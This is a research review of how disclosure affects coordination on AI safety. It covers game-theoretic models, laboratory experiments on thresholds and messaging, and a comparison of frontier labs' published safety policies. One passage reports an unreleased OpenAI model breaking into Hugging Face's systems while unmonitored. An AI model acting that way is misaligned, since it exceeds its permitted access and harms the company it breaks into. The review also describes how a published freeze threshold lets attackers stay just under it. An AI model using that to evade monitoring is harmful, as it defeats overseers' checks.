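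In their model, each actor wants to do what the circumstances call for and also to match what the others do. The strength of the desire to match is r, between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public signal about the circumstances, and each actor also has a private signal with its own independent error. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the signal's error. An actor who cared only about being right would give the public signal a weight of α / (α + β). In equilibrium, actors give it a weight of α / (α + (1 − r)β), which is larger whenever r is above 0. They rely on the public signal more than its accuracy justifies because they expect others to rely on it.

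Suppose many firms must each decide how many days to withhold a faulty feature. Their own tests are typically off by 4 days (the standard deviation), and r is 0.75. A regulator then publishes an estimate. The table shows the average squared error of the firms' decisions, which is the measure of harm to society in this model.

| Typical error of the public estimate | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Average squared error of decisions |
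|---|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | – | – | 16.0 |
| 16 days | 6% | 20% | 20.5 |
| 12 days | 10% | 31% | 21.3 |
| 8 days | 20% | 50% | 20.0 |
| 4 days | 50% | 80% | 10.9 |

A poor public estimate is worse than none, and reducing its error from 16 days to 12 makes the outcome slightly worse. If firms weighted the estimate with an 8-day error according to its accuracy, the average squared error would fall to 12.8 instead of rising to 20.

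In general, a small gain in the precision of the public signal lowers welfare when α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression peaks at one eighth, when r is 0.75, and is zero or negative when r is 0.5 or less. Greater precision can therefore do harm only if actors care more about matching each other than about being right and the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as each actor's private signal.

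Svensson, in *The Social Value of Public Information*, replies that these are very special circumstances and that the result supports transparency. If public and private signals are equally precise, society is better off with the public signal than without it, as in the last row of the table. Cornand and Heinemann, in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, add that people in experiments give public signals less weight than the theory predicts, which also makes overreaction less of a worry.

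Svensson's special circumstances may be less rare in AI than in the economy at large. Regulators get much of their information from developers, so a regulator's first estimate of a fault in one company's model could easily be less than an eighth as precise as the company's own. A hospital group that cannot test the model has no useful private information, and Morris and Shin find that public information always helps such actors. The same early bulletin could therefore mislead developers while helping their customers.

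Their result also depends on how they count the benefits of matching. In their model, others' losses cancel one actor's gain from matching them, so social welfare depends only on how close decisions are to the right one. In an assurance problem, matching itself prevents the harm. Angeletos and Pavan (2005), in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, treat the issue more generally by comparing how much actors want to coordinate with how much coordination is good for everyone. If the two are equal, more accurate information cannot make the actors worse off.

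Publishing plans could even improve the estimates. If four firms in the example each stated how many days they meant to withhold the feature, based only on their own tests, the average of their plans would typically be off by 2 days, compared with 4 for a single firm's plan. Each firm would have to state its plan before seeing the others', because later firms could otherwise copy earlier ones and add no new information. The gain would also be smaller if the firms used similar tests and made the same mistakes.

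### When others believe an announcement

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still be credible if the sender has no reason to lie. In the assurance version of the four-developer example, a developer that means to carry on loses 10 whatever the others do, so it has nothing to gain from falsely promising to suspend. But if it can win customers from developers that suspend, it would make the same promise as a sincere developer to persuade the others to suspend, and the promise would give them no information.

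Soviet claims about long-range missiles in the 1950s show how cheap talk can backfire. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev declared that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the United States would give up the race. Instead, it built faster. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but with so few missiles they had little proof to offer.

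A costly signal is an action that is worth taking only for someone who intends to do what it signals. Suppose a developer can spend 1 on a fallback product that reduces the cost of suspending its main product from 3 to 1.5. If it expects to suspend, it gains 0.5 overall. If it expects to carry on, it wastes 1, so it would build the fallback only if deceiving its rivals were worth more than that. The fallback is therefore better evidence of its intentions than a promise. A deposit that the developer forfeits if it carries on works more like a fine, because it changes the developer's incentives.

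The third possibility is verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that receivers can then come to treat silence as bad news. Suppose four developers have safeguards that block 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of test attacks. Each can prove its figure at no cost, and customers pay more for better protection. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 60%.

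1. The developer at 90% publishes its figure because it is better than the assumed average.
2. Customers now assume that a silent developer blocks 50%, the average of the other three, so the developer at 70% publishes too.
3. The assumed average falls to 40%, and the developer at 50% publishes.
4. Only the developer at 30% is left, and customers can work out its figure whether it publishes or not.

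This outcome doesn't require a law, but it does depend on several other conditions. Proof must cost a developer less than it would gain by publishing. If proof costs as much as 15 percentage points of protection are worth to a developer, the process stops after the second step, because the developer at 50% would gain only 10 points by publishing. Customers must also know that the developers have run the tests. Otherwise, a developer that stays silent about a poor result may be mistaken for one that has nothing to report.

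The argument fails completely when nobody can check the claims. The developer at 30% can then claim 90% as easily as a developer whose true figure is 90%, so customers learn nothing from the figure and have no reason to punish silence. Claims about AI safeguards can often be only partly checked. An outside evaluator can confirm how many known attacks a safeguard blocked last week, but not how many new ones it will block next month. If published tests cover only known attacks, developers may focus their effort on those.

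Plans are harder still to verify, because they concern events that have not happened. An auditor can check that a developer has a working shutdown switch, that someone has the authority to use it at night, and that staff have practised. These checks do not prove that the developer will use the switch when that would mean losing a large customer. Under the Grossman and Milgrom argument, developers can therefore face pressure to reveal test results, and sometimes incidents, but they have much less reason to reveal their response plans unless they can back them with a penalty or some other commitment.

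### Disclosure that reaches the wrong audience

A true and verified warning can still do harm because of how readers respond to it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes the proof, defenders can act on it. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which raises the risk of an accident.

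Laboratories with the most advanced projects have the most to lose from a faster rival, so they hide their findings more often. This is nearly the reverse of Grossman and Milgrom's result. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of the published warnings.

Rewarding laboratories for warnings leads them to issue more, but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. With a larger reward in the same example, the shares that publish rise to 33% and 50%, the rival speeds up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue a warning at all. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because the laboratory would also suffer from an accident and so publishes only when the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger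 from a faster rival. Warnings reduce risk less reliably if the rival's speeding up mainly endangers outsiders whose losses the laboratory does not count. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who report in good faith, can also make them less reliable, because Ding treats that protection as a form of reward.

When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings, the rival speeds up after only 8% of the public warnings, and more laboratories of both kinds report. The reduction in the probability of an accident grows from 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points. Both reductions are small compared with the example's starting probability of 3.6%, partly because only a fifth of projects produce a dangerous finding. Ding chose the numbers for illustration, not as estimates for real companies. A secret warning can also be worse than a public one if few defenders receive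 it.

Disclosure can also reach attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between software defenders and attackers when a developer releases a more capable AI model. If both sides receive it at once, defenders may be no safer, because attackers improve too. If defenders receive it first, they can use the head start to protect themselves. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the paper uses a panel of language models to convert benchmark results into probabilities.

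Publishing a response plan can also help attackers. If a bank announces that it will freeze its AI system after 100 suspicious requests in an hour, a thief can send 99 to avoid the freeze, and someone who wants to disrupt the bank can send 101 to trigger it. The bank could tell the public that it will freeze the system, who will decide and how customers can reach the bank afterwards, but give the exact threshold only to its regulator and the developer.

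Competitors can exploit a published plan without breaking any rule. If a developer says it would suspend its coding assistant for two weeks after a serious leak, rival sales teams learn when to call its customers. In the variant of the four-developer example where any three suspensions prevent the attack, if three developers publicly commit to suspending, the fourth learns that it can safely keep operating.

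Disclosing information about incidents and tests can also encourage free riding. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, so that too few enter. Requiring the first entrant to disclose more about what went wrong would probably strengthen this incentive to wait. But in their model the advantage of being first can also make firms deploy too early, and in that case a stronger incentive to wait would help.

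### Conditions and predicted effects

The table shows what these models and the earlier assurance and free-riding examples predict. The rows on plans are the least certain because the race models do not include disclosure of plans, so those predictions come from the simpler examples.

| Type of problem | What actors disclose | Can others check it? | Audience | Timing | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
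| Race in which each side sets its safety once | Capabilities | Yes | Rivals | Before they choose | Harmful if hostile rivals are close and small leads decide the race; often helpful if luck matters more |
| Race in which firms can change speed | Internal capabilities | Yes | Rivals | Soon after each advance | Helps them pace at intermediate levels of danger |
| Assurance problem | Plans to take a precaution | Yes, or a penalty backs them | Everyone whose action is needed | Before anyone must act | Helps if enough actors plan to take it |
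| Assurance problem | Plans to take a precaution | No | Everyone whose action is needed | Before anyone must act | Helps only if insincere actors gain nothing from being believed |
| Free riding | Plans to take a precaution | Yes or no | Others who could contribute | Before they act | No help without a penalty or reward; harmful if others can then relax |
| Actors want to match each other | A public estimate of the danger | Everyone knows how precise it is | All of them | Before they choose | Usually helps; can harm if far less precise than what they already know |
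| Customers choosing among products | Quality of safeguards | Yes, cheaply | Customers | Before they buy | Pushes others to disclose, and silence becomes bad news |
| Customers choosing among products | Quality of safeguards | No | Customers | Before they buy | Little effect, because weak firms can make the same claims |
| Rival could catch up | Proof of a dangerous capability | Yes | The public | Before defenders have acted | Lowers risk if voluntary and unrewarded; large rewards can reverse this |
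| Rival could catch up | Proof of a dangerous capability | Yes | Defenders, in confidence | Before defenders have acted | Lowers risk further if enough defenders receive it |
| Attackers could exploit a flaw | Details of the flaw or exact triggers | Yes | The public | Before a repair | Harmful unless defenders can act faster than attackers |

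## Laboratory experiments on thresholds, beliefs and communication

Most of these models assume that people work out their best choice and expect others to do the same. Economists test that assumption by having volunteers play similar games for money. The experiments below provide the most evidence on whether people keep the promises they make to a group and whether hearing each other's plans helps them act together.

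### Paying to avert a shared loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play a single game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 and could give up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each chip given paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. A separate payment of €20 ensured that nobody went home in debt.

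One hundred students played with a threshold of exactly 150 chips. The other four hundred knew only the range it would fall in, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed. The average threshold was always 150 chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Average pledge | Average contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups of ten that averted the loss |
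|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 0 for certain; 1 had a 7% chance |

Cooperation broke down between the second row and the third, where Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted it would. Suppose a group is one chip short of the top of the range, and a player is deciding whether to add an expensive chip, which costs €1 and returns 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip cuts the player's chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so the player should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only 75 cents to the player, who is better off not buying it, even though it would reduce the ten members' combined expected loss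 by €7.50. The game changes from an assurance problem to a free-riding problem when the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

By the same formula, the 140-to-160 game would have become an assurance problem again if the loss had been €19 instead of €15, or if expensive chips had cost 80 cents each. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test either change.

The first and last rows come from an experiment they published in 2012. In that experiment, uncertainty about the size of the loss, as opposed to the position of the threshold, made no difference to cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports, in a summary of this research, that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

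### Mengesha's reading of the threshold games

Mengesha cites the 2014 experiment as evidence for the coordination gap. In Mengesha's interpretation, cooperation collapses when the location or consequences of a threshold are uncertain, because each actor is unsure how others will respond and so doubts that joint action will happen.

The experiment does not support that mechanism well. In all five treatments, every player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution before anyone contributed, and the whole group saw these proposals and pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg varied what players knew about the threshold, but not what they knew about one another's plans. Beyond the break-even width, a player certain that the other nine would pay in full would still have gained by holding back a chip, so better information about the others could not have removed that incentive. The reference to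 consequences is also mistaken, given the earlier finding on the size of the loss.

Players trusted each other less as the range widened. In a questionnaire after the game, 47% of players in each of the first two treatments said they had trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges, compared with 27% in the 140-to-160 treatment and 10% in the widest. They had good reason for this, since the average pledge rose slightly as the range widened while the average contribution fell by half. When the threshold was certain, 71% of players said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would give or to build trust, whereas with the widest range, 66% said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. The distrust looks more like a result of the free riding than its cause, though the experiment cannot separate the two.

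Mengesha's mechanism fits the 145-to-155 game better. The safe total there was 155, which ten people cannot split equally in whole chips, so some had to give more than others. When pledges added up to less than 150, some players raised their contributions to fill the gap and others cut theirs. When the threshold was known, low pledges almost always led people to give more. Doubt about what others would do probably did keep some of these groups from reaching 155, the total that was sure to prevent the loss.

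Other experiments have varied this doubt more directly. In one by Wit and Wilke (1998), listed by Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertainty about the threshold reduced contributions most when players were also very unsure what the others would do. It is one of several studies that gave participants false information about the game and their pay, so it is weaker evidence. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reports a cleaner test, using repeated games in which players could profit by colluding. A model based on players' uncertainty about each other's choices predicted when collusion would succeed, even when the number of players changed. The model stopped predicting success once the experimenters gave players an explicit device for coordinating, as one would expect if that uncertainty had determined the outcome.

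### Games that the weakest effort decides

In the threshold games, players who gave more could make up for those who gave less. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which nobody could make up for another player's low choice. In groups of 14 to 16, each person privately chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

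Players in this game cannot gain by free riding, because anyone who expects the others to choose 7 does best by choosing 7 too. Even so, choices fell quickly to 1 over ten rounds and stayed there. In four of six sessions, the experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a number above the lowest, and the groups soon reached the best outcome. When the experimenters restored the cost, choices fell to 1 again.

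Pairs did much better. Two people who played together repeatedly reached 7, although pairs that changed partners did not. As with the four developers and their flawed feature, players in a bigger group need more confidence in each member. If players consider only 7 and 1, choosing 7 gains or loses them 60 cents compared with choosing 1, so it is worthwhile only if there is a better than even chance that all the others will choose 7 too. A player must therefore be more than 50% sure of a single partner, but more than 95% sure of each of the others in a group of 15 if they choose independently.

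This is mildly encouraging for the few companies that train the most advanced models, but less so for the thousands of businesses that use them. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, describes several ways to help larger groups coordinate. Weber (2005) found that small groups that had learned to coordinate kept doing so as they grew, if they grew slowly and newcomers knew the group's history. An industry body that wants its members to respond together might therefore do better to start with a few and add others one at a time.

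Van Huyck and colleagues later auctioned the right to play a related game, and the coordination failure disappeared. Players who had paid to enter had reason to avoid choices that were sure to lose them money, and they could infer from the price that the others had the same reason.

Groups can also learn from emergencies that are never quite the same. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) had groups of eight play 75 rounds of a two-person game with a risky option and a safe one, changing the payoffs and labels every round. In the last ten rounds, people chose the risky option, which was best for both players if both chose it, about 90% of the time, even when the safe one was fairly attractive.

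### One-way and two-way messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let players send free, non-binding messages before a coordination game. If both partners took a risk, each earned 1,000 points. A player who took it alone earned nothing, and playing safe always earned 800, so the risk was worthwhile only for a player more than 80% sure that the other would take it too. Ellingsen and Östling (2009) report in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that no pairs reached the 1,000-point outcome without messages, compared with 53% when one partner could announce a choice and 91% when both could.

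Two matching messages reassure both players, whereas a single message leaves its sender unsure whether the partner believed it. An exchange of response plans would aim to provide roughly the same reassurance as two-way messages. The benefit depends on the payoffs, though. When Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) repeated the game with two-way messages, 70% of pairs reached the better outcome, compared with 2% without messages. They then changed the safe option so that it paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. This gave even a player who meant to play safe a reason to talk the partner into taking the risk, and only 19% of pairs reached the better outcome. The temptation to mislead may not explain the whole drop, because players also needed to be more confident that their partner would take the risk before taking it themselves (87.5%, up from 80%).

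Companies that compete for customers are closer to the second version, because each gains from persuading its rivals to suspend their products, whether or not it plans to suspend its own.

Two-way communication is not always better than one-way. In another version, tested by Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), one-way messages brought 52% of pairs to the better outcome and two-way messages only 34%. One-way messages have a clearer advantage when players want to coordinate but prefer different choices, like two companies that need a common format for warnings but each prefer their own. In Cooper, DeJong and colleagues' *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 95% when one player could announce a choice, and 55% when both could. When only one player announces a choice, the other can follow it, but when both do, each can announce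 its own favourite, which leaves the disagreement unresolved.

For an AI incident, this suggests agreeing beforehand who will announce first on matters such as timing or format, and having everyone confirm that they will take part. Larger groups seem to need confirmation from every member. In Blume and Ortmann's version of the weakest-effort game, all players could announce the number they intended to choose, and groups quickly coordinated on the best outcome. Ellingsen and Östling quote a review by Camerer and Weber, which concludes that large groups reach that outcome only if all players send messages that everyone knows about.

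An outsider's advice can also help. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player experiment by Bangun and colleagues (2006) in which the experimenter recommended the risky choice. People followed the advice both when it was common knowledge and when it was almost common knowledge. Rubinstein's generals would have needed full common knowledge, so real people appear to tolerate small gaps in what they know about each other better than the generals would.

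### Watching what others do

Showing players what the others did has had mixed effects. Devetag and Ortmann find that showing small groups everyone's past choices helps on balance. But when Van Huyck and colleagues gave their large groups this information, it did not prevent the collapse. Knowing who chose a low number helps little if nobody can rule out another low number in the next round.

Visibility also did little in a study modelled on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries publish pledges and review each other's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had players set a group target, make pledges, contribute, and judge one another's behaviour. The review was more likely to change targets and pledges than contributions, and where it increased contributions, the effect was relatively small.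 A public register of AI response plans could similarly lead to fuller plans but much the same behaviour in an emergency.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the closest experiment to an AI race. It analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online to play companies developing a technology. Pairs played at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. The leader at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had taken risks could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, for a player who chose unsafe development every time,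 and proportionally lower for those who chose it less often.

The prize gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. If one chose unsafe development once, that player would win outright and earn about 99 points on average, even in the most dangerous treatment.

Players could see each other's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected less unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were 80–90% higher if the rival had just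 chosen it. In one analysis, players who were ahead were also less likely to take risks after both had played safe.

These patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every pair could see each other's past behaviour and position in the race, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding the rival's moves would have made people safer or more reckless. Players could not tell each other what they would do next, or promise to slow down if the other did. The risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI accident could also harm rivals and the public.

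### From students to companies

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because many of the things that prevent it in experiments, such as talking and dealing with the same people again, are normal in real life. Some of this should hold for AI, since the main developers know who their rivals are and will meet them again, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew each other only by a letter from A to J and played for real once. In an experiment by Clark and Sefton (2001), 60% of players who knew they would keep the same partner began by taking a risk that was better for both players if both took it, compared with 30% of those who would be changing partners. Companies with a reputation to protect may well keep more of their promises than anonymous students did.

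Higher stakes could make coordination harder or easier. In the game with a known threshold, a student earned €12.50 if everyone contributed an equal share of the 150 chips and lost €4 if nobody contributed, excluding the separate €20. A company that suspends a major product could lose millions of dollars. Losses that large make it more tempting to break a promise, but they also give the company more reason to plan carefully and demand proof from the others.

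The games were clearer than a real AI incident is likely to be. Barrett and Dannenberg gave their student participants numerical examples, test questions, a calculator and five practice rounds, and each student could work out what any combination of choices would pay. All ten players had the same options and costs. In a real AI incident, a developer, a hospital and a regulator have different powers, and none of them may know what losses a shutdown would cause the other two.

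The students also agreed about the danger. Their average guess of the threshold was between 149 and 151 in each of the four uncertain treatments, because they had all seen the same wheel. AI companies have no comparable source of shared information, and two that disagree about the danger may fail to coordinate even if they know each other's plans, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race.

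## What published safety policies reveal about planned responses

Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games had to announce a pledge before contributing, whereas AI developers choose what to announce. For many developers, the closest thing to a pledge is a frontier safety policy, the kind of document that Mengesha criticised. Developers began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and some laws now require them.

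### How researchers compare the policies

METR, the testing organisation that first proposed such policies, checked twelve of them for nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve covered safeguards on released models, accountability, and how the developer would update the policy. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements concerns warning customers or rivals, or who acts first when an emergency involves several organisations. METR chose the elements, so the policies may still address these matters, but the omission fits Mengesha's complaint that the policies cover only prevention.

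This kind of count records whether a policy includes an element, but not how strong the element is. Meta and xAI both count as having capability thresholds. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A rival that believed Meta's statement could base plans on it, but could hardly do so with xAI's.

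The counts also go out of date quickly. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the replacement four times.

Outsiders cannot tell from a published policy whether the company follows it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from its policy's first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and outsiders know about the lapses because Anthropic chose to publish them.

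The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The text of OpenAI's policy would be the same in either case. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not been monitoring an unreleased model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

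### Triggers, decisions and deadlines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI has two policies: the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it wrote for its own purposes, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. In September 2026 it added a voluntary procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

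| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Thresholds for known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems with sensitive access, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels of biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes also the board and an outside trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
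| What follows | A published argument about whether the benefits justify the risks, with delay promised only in certain situations | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Safeguards, and an argument that they are adequate, before general release |
| Who learns of it, and how fast | The public, every three to six months, or within 30 days for a riskier model in internal use | Authorities, by the legal deadline; the public, within 6 or 12 business days for simpler incidents | Governments, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, with no fixed deadline |

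The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic blames a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

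In its place Anthropic now makes commitments that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose help with research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

1. It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
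2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions match theirs.

In a third situation, which seems more likely than either of the others, several competitors are close behind and Anthropic cannot judge their safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

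The second promise resembles the assurance problem faced by the four developers with a flawed feature, since Anthropic will hold back if it can see that everybody else is being careful. Rivals that want Anthropic to be cautious therefore have a reason to show their safeguards. But one rival that keeps its safeguards hidden is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was easier to understand, but not necessarily a better guide to what the company would do. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include terms for revising them, so a developer could always change such a promise before it became hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) presents the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It does so in one respect, because the new Risk Reports must include some of the reasoning that Mengesha found missing and explain how much a comparison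 with competitors influenced that reasoning.

However, the reports can be out of date. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier, so the information in the latest one can be seven months old. The policy requires separate analyses of some new models sooner, but it sets no deadline for warning customers or rivals in an emergency.

OpenAI's policy was put to the test in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had not placed any earlier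 model at that level.

A reader of the *Preparedness Framework* could have predicted that OpenAI would require safeguards while Astra was still in development, but not what those safeguards would be. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20% more computing power, and it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. In April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so the document was not much of a commitment. The Astra episode gives this objection some support, because OpenAI responded to its own trigger but worked out much of the response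 at the time.

Rivals now have to piece together OpenAI's plans from several sources. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks should precede any further frontier training of a certain type, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described its current practice. By then, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

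The *Frontier Governance Framework* also confirms that at least one developer has an emergency plan that outsiders cannot read in full. OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan has procedures for judging how serious an incident is, notifying internal teams and containing the damage. The public framework describes these procedures in a few paragraphs but does not give the severity levels or the action that goes with each.

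OpenAI's disclosure procedure is faster than Anthropic's reporting cycle but still slow for an emergency. Incidents that need no further investigation go on a six-business-day track, and those that need a little investigation go on a 12-day track. Complex cases involving other organisations will generally take longer, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. If the flaw in the hypothetical case had gone onto the fastest track on Monday, the deadline would have been Tuesday of the following week. A flaw affecting a hospital group and a bank would probably not qualify for that track.

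Google DeepMind commits to less in its framework. It defines its critical levels as capabilities that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, and it aims to inform governments about the worst cases. A government can expect a message but cannot tell from the framework when it would come, or whether Google would already have withdrawn the model.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets two kinds of thresholds, "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that stays below the yellow lines can go into routine use with continued monitoring. If a model crosses a yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. This links triggers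 to responses more simply than the American policies do. But the laboratory wrote the framework as guidance for developers of general-purpose AI, so it does not show what Moonshot or Alibaba would do if one of their models crossed a red line.

### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

Some developers have reserved the right to be less careful if a rival is careless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examines these clauses. It counts thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025: the twelve in METR's comparison (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia) and Shanghai AI Laboratory. At least six of the thirteen explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models.

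The six differ a good deal:

- **Anthropic** could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival's model had reached High or Critical capability without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.
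- **Google DeepMind** could adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
- **Meta** set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which makes the availability of other models part of the test.
- **Microsoft** and **Amazon** compared their models with other available tools, which might include competitors' models.

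Only the first two plainly allowed a developer to lower safeguards because a rival's were weaker. Google DeepMind's clause was narrower, and the other three companies could argue that they were doing ordinary risk assessment. Williams and colleagues accept measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline such as the tools available in 2023, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline has killed more passengers.

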